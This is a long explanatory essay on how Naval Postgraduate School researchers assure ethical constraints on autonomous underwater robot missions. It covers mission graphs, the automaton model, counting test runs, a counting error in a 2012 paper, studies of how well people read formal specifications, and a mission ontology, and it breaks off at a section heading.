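# Assuring ethical constraints on robot missions built from verified primitive behaviours

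## How an operator could answer for a robot's mission

An autonomous robot carries out a task without a person steering it. The people who send it out usually set limits, such as an area it must not enter, a distance it must keep from ships, or an action it may take only with permission. Assuring those limits means having good grounds to believe, both before the robot leaves and while it works, that it will keep to them. This is hardest when nobody can contact the robot after launch. Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so a submerged vehicle may work for hours or days out of contact. A human crew would use its judgement or surface and ask, but a robot does only what its software and orders provide for. If it runs into a fishing boat or takes part in an attack on the wrong ship, a person has to answer for that because the robot cannot.

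Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee of the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, propose that the person who approves a robot's mission, the operator, should answer for it. They think an operator can fairly take this on if the mission consists only of primitive behaviours. A primitive behaviour is a task, such as searching an area, that the robot can already do and report on, and that counts as one indivisible step in the mission. Each step is a goal. The operator attaches constraints to the goals or to the whole mission. Constraints are conditions that must stay true and that always have a yes-or-no answer. The goals, the branches between them and the constraints make up the mission orders.

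Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, give no-fly zones, time limits and prior permission as examples of constraints. They argue that a navy can use orders of this kind to make one person legally and morally responsible for defining a mission correctly and ethically. Strictly, this is responsibility for the orders, and it is harder to say whether it extends to everything the robot then does.

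### The commander and the distant ship

The model for this is ordinary naval command. A commander answers for a mission's success or failure and for its conduct, often with little or no contact with the unit carrying it out. This is reasonable because the commander can make sure of certain things beforehand. The unit must be qualified, meaning trained for the task. It must understand its orders, and either acknowledge them or reply that it cannot carry them out. It must also be able to tell how the task is going, including whether it is still within any limits on how it may proceed. On the NPS view, an operator who launches an unfit robot deserves the blame for what follows, just as a commander does who sends out an unfit crew.

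These conditions also apply to robots, but qualification carries over best. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report written with the defence company Raytheon, recommends that the Navy qualify robots much as it qualifies sailors, and sketches four grades. A robot at the lowest grade may help to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, in close coordination with the human commander. A robot at the highest grade may use lethal force in waters where an opponent is practising deception, but only after a human has confirmed the target's identity and authorised the attack. Status reporting carries over only if the robot has the sensors and software for it.

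The analogy between a robot and a crew is weaker when it comes to understanding orders. A crew that understands its orders knows their purpose, so it can fill a gap or object to an instruction that makes no sense. The NPS group acknowledges that today's robots cannot refuse an order by reasoning from general principles. The operator therefore has to do nearly all the understanding, and must write into the orders whatever a good crew would have supplied without being asked, including what to do when a step fails.

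### Three requirements

The group argues that people can answer for outcomes they could have foreseen and prevented, so a mission must follow a course that its operator can foresee. They set three requirements for this.

*Semantic correctness* means that the operator has a rigorous definition of the mission and fully understands it. The operator must be able to confirm that the robot will move from each goal to the next as intended in all foreseeable circumstances. The example mission in most of the group's papers (search an area, take a sample, search another area, meet a second vehicle, go home) is small enough for a person to trace every branch.

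*Consistent clarity* means that the robot runs the mission the operator approved. An operator might fully understand a mission, but the software that later translates it into commands for the vehicle might change its meaning. There must be no way for the meaning of the orders to change between approval and execution.

*Executable composition* means that the mission consists only of primitive behaviours that this particular vehicle performs reliably. The vehicle must also recognise when it cannot complete a goal, check its constraints continually, and detect an imminent violation, meaning that it will soon break a constraint unless it changes what it is doing.

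The operator can foresee what the robot will do only if the operator reads the orders correctly, the robot runs those same orders, and it runs them well. Even then, the foresight is fairly coarse. The operator knows which goal will follow each success or failure, but not what the robot will meet at sea or how well it will judge what it meets. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) concede this in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, where they make the large assumption that the robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to breach a constraint.

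The wording of the requirements has also changed. In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues ask for mission descriptions that both the operator and the robot can understand. This is weaker than a ban on any change of meaning, because two descriptions can both be understandable and still differ in meaning. The argument about responsibility depends on the stricter version.

### Three levels of control

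The proposal is based on the Rational Behavior Model (RBM), a software design from 1993. RBM splits the robot's control into three levels, modelled on the division of labour on a crewed submarine.

The strategic level corresponds to the commanding officer. It issues a goal, such as "Search Area A", and then waits. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes this level as working purely in logic, without numbers or any sense of continuous time or space. It chooses the next goal based only on the result of the last one.

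The tactical level corresponds to the officers on watch. To search the area, it plans a route and steers the vehicle along it with orders such as "come right to course 090". It also tracks where the vehicle is and what else is nearby, so the robot first detects trouble with a constraint at this level. That makes it the natural place for a runtime monitor, the software that checks constraints while the robot operates.

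The execution level corresponds to the junior crew members at the controls. A typical command is "Left rudder 30 degrees". The software at this level drives rudders, diving planes and propellers, and has to react in real time.

When the search ends, the tactical level reports the outcome to the strategic level, which moves to whichever goal the orders prescribe for that outcome. The split between levels matters for responsibility because it determines what the operator has to read. The strategic level is short, and a naval officer who does not program can follow it. The operator trusts the levels below because other people have already tested them. Controlling a robot at sea remains complex, but the RBM moves most of that complexity into the primitive behaviours, which the operator does not read.

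### From Phoenix to the 2020 report

The group learned to distrust artificial intelligence at the strategic level from its first vehicle, Phoenix. NPS tested Phoenix, an underwater robot about 6 feet long and roughly 600 pounds, at sea in the mid-1990s. Its designers assumed that software would need artificial intelligence to replace a submarine's commander. They gave Phoenix a separate computer running Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning, to work out the course of the mission from a set of rules and facts. It performed well at sea. But Brutzman and colleagues report that the experience convinced them that nobody can, in general, formally prove such human-style reasoning correct for a given mission. They could infer little from the sea tests about what the rules might produce in a new situation.

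The mission control on Aries, which replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s, used finite-state logic. Each mission had a fixed set of steps, and the result of each step determined the next one. Because the number of possible outcomes was finite, the researchers could check them all and show that they had programmed each mission as they intended.

Neither vehicle ran with ethical constraints. The group began working on those only in the early 2010s, when its members started to think about larger and more powerful robots. In 2012 Brutzman, McGhee and Davis presented a mission controller with ethics checks at a conference in Southampton. The following year Brutzman and colleagues described a test program in which, before each task, a person typed yes or no to whether the robot could carry it out ethically. They treated a "no" as a failure of the task, but suggested that such refusals could have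 a separate outcome. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) built the method in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* on that idea, so a goal can now end in success, in failure or on a constraint.

The 2018 article appeared in the *IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering*. The freely available full-length text is an earlier draft, which the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2017) lists under a slightly different title as submitted on 28 January 2017. The printed article may differ from the draft in some details.

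By the 2020 report, the group had worked out four naval missions, including the sailor overboard, an attack by pirates and a decoy on a hospital ship. It had simulated the first in eight phases, with people supplying the responses. The sea trials and the ethical constraints come from different decades of the project. The trials are decent evidence that a layered controller with simple mission logic can run a real vehicle in the ocean. The evidence for the constraints comes from simulation and people typing answers, which tests the logic of the orders but not the robot's own ability to answer the questions.

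### Limits on ordinary missions

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had proposed an armed robot that would reason about right and wrong itself, with a software analogue of guilt to restrain its use of force. Brutzman and colleagues reject this more ambitious approach for two reasons. The first is that nobody had built such a machine, an objection that is weaker now because AI systems in 2026 reason far better than anything available in 2013. The second applies however good the AI is. An operator cannot walk through the decisions of a robot that works out its ethics on the spot, so the operator cannot foresee them and, on the group's own account of responsibility, cannot properly answer for them.

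They also make a positive argument, based on how armed forces behave. Military units deal with moral difficulties mostly by following orders within rules of engagement, the standing rules on when and how they may use force, rather than by inventing an ethics for each operation. On this view, an ethical mission is an ordinary mission with boundaries, and the task is to write them down.

The 2013 paper gives the example of a robot following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve, which the law forbids the robot to enter. The robot detects that it has reached a restriction and either aborts and returns to base or refers the decision to its commanders. It does not weigh the value of the pursuit against that of the preserve. Both responses are fallbacks, actions fixed in advance for when a goal fails or a constraint is at risk. Referral needs a working communications link, so the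 realistic fallback for a robot out of contact is to abort.

This is a cautious way to run a robot, and the authors apply it in a setting where it is easier to use. They note that there are few civilians below the surface of the sea, that charts show most of what lies on the seabed, and that trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. They expect the approach to work for civilian robots and in other settings too, but the constraints would be much harder to write for a street or a land battlefield. Other researchers have tried to build systems that handle conflicts between ethical priorities, whereas Brutzman and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that their work assumes the mission plan has already resolved them. If two constraints conflict in a way the planners did not foresee, the robot has no way to weigh them against each other.

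### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which shows that the specification describes what people want. The difference matters to an operator because a robot can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm if the specification is wrong.

In the 2020 report's hospital-ship mission, an adversary makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. Brutzman and colleagues wrote two sets of orders for the defending robots in the same formal language. Under the first, the robots react at once to the signals and attack a friendly or neutral vessel, which is a war crime. The second includes deliberate checks that stop the automatic counterattack. Robots following the faulty set would do exactly what their orders specified, so verifying their behaviour against those orders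 could not reveal the fault.

The NPS papers use "validation" more loosely, applying it to software checks that the orders have the right form and contain no contradictions. The check for contradictions uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that a program can reason over. By the definitions above, most of this is verification, because it compares the orders with rules about their form and consistency. Validation in the stricter sense happens when people who know the sea and the law read the orders, rehearse them, watch them run in simulation and ask whether this is what they want. The NPS group also relies on that human review, and the case for holding an operator responsible depends more on it than on the software.

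### Where the project stands

The 2022 paper is the latest research result listed on the project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, which is marked as updated on 9 March 2024. The site provides the missions, ontology and test programs under an open-source licence. There, the group proposes very large numbers of tests in realistic virtual environments, followed by certification in field experiments and naval exercises, with commanders as well as engineers deciding when a robot is qualified. The site reports no sea trial of a mission with ethical constraints.

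In newer work at the school, Fasano and Silva (2026) approach the problem through procurement. Their project, which is separate from Brutzman's, concerns AI in unmanned undersea vehicles. They start by observing that programme managers still lack standardised processes for validating how AI behaves inside older command-and-control systems.

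## Writing the mission as a graph that people can test completely

The NPS group keeps each mission small enough that people can try out every course it could take before the robot leaves, so that an operator can fully understand it. They write it as a mission graph, a diagram or short program that shows which goal follows each outcome of the previous goal. A computer can list every possible run of such a mission, an advantage over most robot software. But people still have to notice when a run is wrong, and the evidence that they can do this reliably is fairly weak.

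### The search-and-sample mission

The group's standard example, the search-and-sample mission, has five goals. In *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) wrote it as orders for a crewed submarine and then turned them into a program. The table lists the branches.

| Goal | Task | If it succeeds | If it fails | If it would be unethical |
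|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 2 | Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | (no instruction) |
| 3 | Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Abort |
| 4 | Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Abort |
| 5 | Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The last column comes from two ethical constraints that the authors added to the mission. Under Constraint 1, the robot goes to Goal 4 if it cannot search Area A ethically. Under Constraint 2, it aborts the mission if it cannot carry out Goal 3, 4 or 5 ethically. Neither constraint covers Goal 2. (The group later wrote six more concrete constraints for the same mission, such as a minimum distance from shipping.)

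Turning the orders into a graph forces some decisions. The orders for the crewed submarine mentioned the trip home only as the way to finish after Goal 2 or Goal 4, and did not cover what to do if the submarine could not get there. A robot needs an explicit branch for that case, so the graph adds the return trip as Goal 5 and has two endings, "mission complete" and "mission abort". The abort ending still has no command attached to it. The vehicle will be in the water when it aborts, and the orders leave open whether it should surface, stop or drift.

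### The Mission Execution Automaton

The group's mathematical model of a mission like this is the Mission Execution Automaton. An automaton here is an abstract machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when it receives a symbol. The states are the goals and the symbols are the robot's reports on how each goal turned out. The full definition has eight parts, M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F):

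- Q is the finite set of states. The example has seven, one for each goal and one for each ending.
- Γᵢ is the set of commands that start a behaviour, such as "Search Area A".
- Γᵣ is the finite set of responses that a behaviour can return.
- b is a blank command. It starts nothing, so no response comes back and the automaton stays where it is.
- δ is the transition function. It takes a state and a response and gives the next state.
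- γ is the behaviour-call function. It takes a state and gives the command to issue there.
- q₀ is the state in which the mission begins.
- F is the set of final states, in which the mission is over.

The group adds a set C of constraints and a function τ that picks out the ones that apply in each state.

In the example, the automaton begins in the state for Goal 1. The function γ gives the command "Search Area A", and the top level of the robot's software issues it and waits. If the response is "success", δ gives Goal 2. If it is "failure", δ gives Goal 3. If it is "constraint", because the robot was about to breach a limit, δ gives Goal 4.

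The 2012 program asked about ethics only once per goal, before the goal began. With "constraint" as a third outcome, an ethical constraint can also end a goal partway through. The third outcome adds no computational power, since two yes-or-no questions can replace one three-way branch. But it does make the planner consider three outcomes for every goal, because δ must be defined for every combination of state and response. The table above could not serve as a transition function until the empty cell at Goal 2 was filled. The 2012 program filled it with an abort that was not in the written constraints. Aborting is sensible there, but on the NPS account of responsibility, that choice belongs to the operator.

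A short general-purpose program, the Mission Execution Engine, runs any mission in this form. Brutzman and colleagues wrote it as about a dozen rules in Prolog. The engine sets the current goal to 1, then keeps carrying out whichever goal is current until it reaches one of the two endings. It stays the same from mission to mission, so engineers need to test it only once. It also works the same way whether the responses come from a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, so a person who types "yes" and "no" tests the same top-level logic that the robot will follow at sea.

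### No loops above, time-outs below

The group often points out that their automaton generalises the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine is a finite set of states connected to an unlimited tape that it can read and write. A Mission Execution Automaton has a robot or a person in place of the tape. In this general form, it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

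This generality would be a serious drawback for an operator. No procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop, and a machine that may run forever has no complete list of runs to test. So in practice the group bans loops from the mission graph, along with goals that the robot can never reach and goals that it can never leave. Without loops or a tape, the automaton is a flowchart in which the robot only moves forward, so a mission with five goals ends after at most five. A program can confirm that a graph has this form, and Brutzman and colleagues noted in 2013 that standard methods exist for detecting loops and unreachable states.

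The drawback is that the operator cannot write "keep trying until it works". A robot that should make two attempts at a sample needs either two sampling goals or a sampling behaviour that counts its own attempts. The group prefers to put repetition inside the primitive behaviours. For example, a robot searching an area with unknown obstacles may repeat the same steps many times. It moves to a new patch of seabed, looks for its target, and moves on. When it reaches a dead end, it backs up and marks the patch as blocked. Engineers can test that each branch of this procedure leads to the right next step, but they cannot try it on every possible seabed.

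If the search has not finished when its time-out expires, the robot reports failure and the mission follows the graph's existing branch for failure. This branch is the same whether the cause was a strong current, a software bug or a maze of rocks. Time-outs also limit the length of the whole mission to the sum of the time-outs along its longest route.

Time-outs protect only against searches that run too long. They don't catch a search that finishes on time but wrongly reports success, or one that damages something in its first five minutes. If the limit is too short, the robot will abandon searches that were going well, and the operator will see far more of the failure branches than the planners expected.

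### Counting the runs

With loops gone, it is easy to work out how many tests a complete rehearsal needs. Let N(g) be the number of different answer sequences that can follow once the robot starts goal g. An ending counts as 1. For any other state,

N(g) = the sum of N(δ(g, r)) over all the responses r that are possible at g.

This is easiest to apply backwards from the last goal. In the plain 2012 program, without ethics checks, Goal 5 has one question (is the robot back at base?) with two answers, so N(5) = 2. The robot carries on whatever the outcome of Goals 3 and 4, so each of them also has a count of 2. From Goal 2 the robot goes to Goal 3 or Goal 5, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. From Goal 1 it goes to Goal 2 or Goal 3, which gives 4 + 2 = 6. The program's three yes-or-no questions need six tests rather than eight because the question about the sample is skipped if the search of Area A fails.

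To rehearse the mission, one person plays the robot's tactical officer. The program prints a command, such as "Search Area A!", and a question about whether it succeeded, and the person types an answer. The authors went through all six sequences this way and agreed that the program did what they intended.

By reading whole runs, they also found that the orders themselves might be wrong. Comparing the program with the orders could not have revealed this, because the graph matched the orders exactly. If the robot fails to get a sample in Area A, it goes straight home, when it might be better to try Area B. It also carries on after getting a sample, which makes little sense if the purpose of the mission is to get one. They decided that only a higher authority could settle these questions. This is validation in the strict sense, and I think it is the paper's best argument for rehearsal.

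In one run, the robot fails to search Area A, tries Area B, tries the rendezvous and gets home, and the program prints "Mission succeeded". The program never checks whether the second search or the rendezvous worked, so "succeeded" means only that the vehicle came back. The authors write that once reviewers have resolved all their questions about the runs, the code has been "proved correct". That claim is too strong, because a complete rehearsal shows only that the branches match what the reviewers agreed to, and its value depends on how carefully they read the runs.

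### When there are too many runs to read

The number of answer sequences rises quickly as missions grow. If all five goals could end in success, failure or a constraint, and each constraint led where the 2012 program sends it, the same mission would have 41 sequences. A mission with 20 goals in a chain, where each goal has three outcomes and the robot goes on to the next goal after any of them, has 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion, which would take a person 110 years to read at one per second.

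The same chain has only 60 transitions, three for each goal, which a person could check in an afternoon. The automaton has no memory of how it reached a goal, so the 60 transitions determine what it does. If each one is right and the graph has no loops, the robot will take the intended next step at every point in all 3.5 billion sequences, and the mission will always end.

The operator may not accept a whole run even when each step in it is reasonable. Suppose that the purpose of the rendezvous is to hand over the sample. It is reasonable to go to Area B after a failed search of Area A, and reasonable to go from Area B to the rendezvous. Together, these steps send the robot to meet the second vehicle with nothing to hand over. Similarly, the battery may hold enough charge for each goal alone but not for a long series of them.

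Software can answer some of these questions without listing the runs. The most battery power the robot could need from a given goal onwards is what that goal uses plus the largest amount needed from any goal that could follow it. A program can calculate this by working backwards from the last goal, as it does when counting runs, checking each transition once.

Engineers use model checking to answer questions about the order of events. A person writes a property, such as "the robot never starts the rendezvous without a sample", in a formal language, and a program searches the graph for a run that breaks it. The program can treat two runs as one if they have reached the same goal with the same relevant history, because the same things can happen next in both. Here the only relevant history is whether the robot has a sample, so the 20 goals become at most 40 states. If the program finds a run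 that breaks the property, it prints that run, so the reviewer reads one run instead of billions.

The reviewer then has to get the property right. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, warn that a tool will apply a property exactly as written, even if its author has misunderstood it. The same problem arises when software builds a plan directly from a formal specification. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes such a planner for robots and states that its plans are correct only relative to the translated specification, the system's links between words and real places and objects, and its model of the robot's actions.

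### The mistake in the 2012 paper

The 2012 paper is a useful test of human review because the people who checked every run of its small mission had also written the mission. After adding the two ethical constraints, they generated the runs with a rule called "just say no": answer "no" to each question unless that would repeat an earlier run, in which case answer "yes". The program has eight questions, which would allow 256 combinations of answers, but most runs end early. The paper reports that only 19 sequences are possible, that all of them were examined, and that the program incorporates the constraints correctly.

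The printed log contradicts this. Under Constraint 1, a robot that cannot ethically search Area A must go to Goal 4, the rendezvous, and the printed program has the same branch. But in the log's first run, the person answers that the search would be unethical, and the next command is to search Area B, which is Goal 3.

The paper's count of 19 runs is also wrong for the printed program, which has 18. The paper does not show how the authors got 19, but the runs can be counted by working back from Goal 5 in the printed code. At Goal 5 the robot may refuse on ethical grounds, get home or fail to get home, which gives 3 runs. At Goal 4 it either aborts or goes on to Goal 5, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. At Goal 3 it either aborts or goes on to Goal 4, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. At Goal 2 it can abort, go to Goal 3 or go to Goal 5, which gives 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. From Goal 1 it goes to Goal 4, Goal 2 or Goal 3,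 which gives 4 + 9 + 5 = 18.

If an unethical search of Area A leads to Goal 3 instead, as in the log, the sum becomes 5 + 9 + 5 = 19. The final run in the log, where every answer is "yes", also has the number 19 in its prompt. So the test probably did cover 19 cases, using a version of the program that differed from the printed one.

The written constraints do not require an ethics check at Goal 2, so they give yet another total. Without that check, the count at Goal 2 is 5 + 3 = 8.

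| Sequences starting from | Written constraints | Printed program | Logged behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Goal 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Goal 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Goal 1 (whole mission) | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The mistake was easy to miss because a failed search of Area A is supposed to lead to Area B, so the faulty run looks like an ordinary failure. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues printed the same constraint next to the same faulty run. By 2017 the robot went from Area A to the rendezvous in the group's test runs, as Constraint 1 requires.

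No robot was running this mission, and one error in a conference paper is not enough to estimate how often reviewers miss faults. Still, the conditions for catching it were about as favourable as they could be, since the mission had five goals, the reviewers had written it, and the faulty run came first in the log. The full list of runs included the faulty one, but the authors missed it when they compared the runs with the orders. Software could make that comparison by generating one set of runs from the operator's table and another from the program, then reporting any that differ.

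### Can people check a formal specification?

Several research groups have tested how well people read formal specifications of what a robot may do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. A typical statement might require a robot to stay a certain distance from an opponent for the next 20 steps.

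Each participant saw 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. Participants read a specification of the robot's route and decided whether every route that satisfied it would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it allowed the robot to lose, or that no route could satisfy it.

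Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would get about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time could expect to do better than the average participant, at 50%.

People approved specifications too readily. When a specification allowed the robot to lose, they gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop after finding one winning plan, although the question is whether a losing plan exists. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but the 13 who knew them best were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

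The researchers also presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. In the same paper, they looked at 25 publications from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

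In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory with nearly the same title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Fifty-five adults took part, and most judged ten specifications each as valid or invalid in a similar game. Some participants simply answered. Others had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. Some of this second group also had software that rejected any route that broke the specification.

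Average accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. It was 62% for people who answered without drawing routes, 66% for those who drew routes, and 67% for those who drew routes with feedback, but the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Hurley and colleagues judge that this accuracy would be unacceptable for most practical uses.

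Without feedback, about a third of the routes that people drew did not satisfy the specification. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that did satisfy it. They had understood the rules well enough to produce good examples, which seem to have reassured them. An operator who approves a mission after watching three successful rehearsals could make the same mistake, which is a reason to check every run when there are few enough to do so.

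### Reading one run at a time

Other studies separate the tasks of writing a formula, explaining one and judging whether a single run satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues studied linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Over two years they surveyed 90, 57 and 11 students in three successive classes, and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. In the later rounds, people made errors in 15% to 24% of their answers when explaining a formula in English, and in 28% to 47% when writing a formula from an English sentence. The researchers had the lowest error rate on both tasks.

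The most common mistake in writing was leaving out "always". In a robot's orders, this would turn "always stay 1,000 metres from ships" into a rule that applies only at the first moment. People also disagreed about "until". Some thought that "the motor is on until the robot arrives" requires the motor to stop on arrival, but the logical operator does not require this.

A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, supports the idea of rehearsing one run at a time. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers, including some from 24 people recruited through an expert symposium on this kind of logic. The experts were wrong 8% of the time when they judged whether a single run satisfied a formula, 20% when they described formulas and 34% when they wrote them. Students showed the same order of difficulty, with error rates of 27%, 48%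 and 66% among beginners who had only read a textbook.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers more positive evidence. People with no training in logic matched formal queries with descriptions of how a simulated car behaved, and the researchers found the results highly encouraging. But one of the two main causes of error was that some participants did not understand the constraints in a query and mostly ignored them. That error would be serious for an operator who is supposed to answer for a robot's limits.

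None of these studies tested mission graphs, and there are good reasons to expect people to do better with them. A temporal-logic specification can permit an enormous number of routes without listing any, so the reader has to imagine the worst one. A mission graph shows the next step, and if the graph is small, a program can print every run in plain English. An operator would also know the sea and the vehicle, and would have much more at stake than a participant who earns a few dollars for correct answers. Siu and colleagues tried decision trees, the closest thing to a graph in these experiments. The trees did not help, but they showed the parts of a formula rather than a sequence of tasks, so this is only weak evidence against graphs.

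The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over, since an operator also has to decide whether the orders permit anything unacceptable. The results apply most directly to the constraints. "Stay at least 1,000 metres from surface ships throughout Goal 1" is in effect a temporal-logic statement, even in plain English. It permits countless routes, but rehearsing the top level reduces them all to one typed answer about whether the robot kept its distance.

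Reviewers might do better if they had to choose between two versions of a mission instead of approving one, as Siu and colleagues propose among other remedies. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for temporal logic. The tool starts with several candidate formulas, which a language model can supply, and finds runs that one candidate allows and another forbids. A person accepts or rejects each run until one candidate is left. In a trial, people with almost no knowledge of the logic needed a median of 8 to 13 decisions to get through sets of three to nine candidates. The task is therefore short, but these figures don't measure how often people end up with the right formula.

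The same approach would suit mission graphs. Given the program that the NPS group printed in 2012 and the one they apparently ran, it would pick out the runs that begin with a refusal to search Area A. In those runs, one program sends the robot to Area C next and the other to Area B. The reviewer would only have to say which is correct under the orders.

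## Turning ethical rules into constraints and checking the orders by machine

When people rehearse a mission at a keyboard, someone types in whether the robot kept within its limits. At sea the robot has to check this itself, so planners must word each limit in a way that software can test. They must also make sure that the limits don't conflict and that the robot can detect when it is about to break one. Software can do much of this checking before launch, but it can't determine whether the limits are the right ones.

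### Six constraints for the search-and-sample mission

In 2017 the NPS group wrote six constraints for its standard mission. A surface contact is a ship or other object that the robot's sensors have detected at the surface.

| | Constraint | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep navigational accuracy within acceptable limits | Whole mission |
| 2 | Keep all safety equipment fully working | Whole mission |
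| 3 | Keep all mission systems working | Goals 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Stay 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 m deep | Goals 1 to 4 |
| 5 | Be able to detect surface contacts within 5,000 m | Whole mission |
| 6 | Stay at least 1,000 m from detected surface contacts | Individual goals |

A constraint on the whole mission holds from launch to recovery. Planners could get the same effect by attaching it to every goal separately, but a mission-wide constraint is safer when orders change because it also covers any goals added later.

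A constraint on a goal holds only while the robot is working on that goal, so planners can leave it off goals it would interfere with. Constraint 4 does not cover the trip home, presumably because the route may cross a shipping lane. Similarly, if planners attached Constraint 6 to Goal 4 and the second vehicle was waiting at the surface, the robot could never get close enough to meet the vehicle.

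The constraints also depend on each other. Constraint 6 covers only contacts that the robot has detected, so a robot with a broken sensor could satisfy it while heading straight for a ship. Constraint 5 prevents this by requiring working detection out to 5,000 m. Deleting Constraint 5 would make Constraint 6 nearly worthless.

### Why each constraint needs a yes-or-no answer

The NPS group requires every constraint to come out true or false, whether the answer comes from a supervisor, a simulation or the robot's own sensors. At any moment the robot either carries on with its goal or takes the constraint branch, so it could not act on an answer such as "somewhat unsafe". Constraint 1 does not yet meet this requirement, because someone still has to define "acceptable limits" with a number, such as a position error of less than 50 m.

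Sensors often give no clear answer, so in the 2017 position paper Brutzman and colleagues broaden the "constraint" outcome. It can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded. This gives the robot a cautious option, but the mission then follows the same branch for very different problems. Leaving the area makes sense when a fishing boat is approaching, but less so when the robot cannot tell whether its sample bottle is full. Elsewhere, the group treats a time-out as an ordinary failure, so planners need to decide which branch it takes.

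Some rules have no natural yes-or-no test. In the law of war, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Neither harm nor advantage has an agreed unit, and experienced lawyers can disagree about a case even when they accept the same facts. If a programmer chose a threshold for the robot to test, the robot would be enforcing the programmer's opinion. The same difficulty arises outside war. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) observes that what people find obviously reasonable in a situation is very hard to write down as requirements.

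The NPS group leaves such judgements to people. In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues turn rules of engagement into safe zones, periods when an action is permitted, and authority that a commander grants in advance. Whether the commander has authorised an attack on a given target is a yes-or-no question, even if the commander had to think hard about proportionality before deciding. But a commander who cannot contact the robot during the mission has to decide before launch, perhaps days before anyone knows which civilians will be near the target. If the commander cannot responsibly authorise the attack that early, they have to withhold authorisation.

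### The Mission Execution Ontology

Once planners have written the constraints, the NPS group checks the orders with its Mission Execution Ontology, a vocabulary written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). OWL is a standard language for describing kinds of things and the relations between them. A program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from these descriptions and look for contradictions.

The main classes are Mission, Goal, Constraint and Vehicle. Others cover a vehicle's features, the requirements of a goal, and the three ways a goal can end. Two relations connect the orders to a particular robot. *canExecute* links a vehicle to a goal it can complete, and *canIdentify* links a vehicle to a constraint whose imminent violation it can recognise. The group wrote 28 rules about these classes and relations, including the following four.

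| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Mission ⊑ ∃startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1.startsWith | A mission starts with exactly one goal |
| C3 | appliesTo ∘ includes ⊑ appliesTo | A constraint on a mission also applies to every goal in it |
| V4 | hasFeature ∘ canTest ⊑ canIdentify | If a vehicle has a feature that can test a constraint, the vehicle can identify that constraint |
| M6 | performableBy(M,V) ⊑ ∀(hasConstraint(M,C) ∘ canIdentify(V,C)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint on that mission |

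The symbol ⊑ means that whatever fits the left side also fits the right. ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "at least one" and ∀ means "for every". The circle ∘ joins two relations end to end, as "parent" and "brother" combine to make "uncle". The notation in M6 is loose. Written in standard logic, it would mean that if vehicle V can perform mission M, then V can identify every constraint that M has.

The rules' wording and symbols do not always agree. In words, Rule M3 allows a mission with no constraints. In symbols, it is Mission ⊑ ∃hasConstraint.Constraint ⊓ ≥0.hasConstraint. The first condition requires at least one constraint, and the second, "0 or more", adds no further restriction. Either version could be sensible, but an operator who read only the words would misunderstand what the software checks.

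### A vehicle that cannot detect ships

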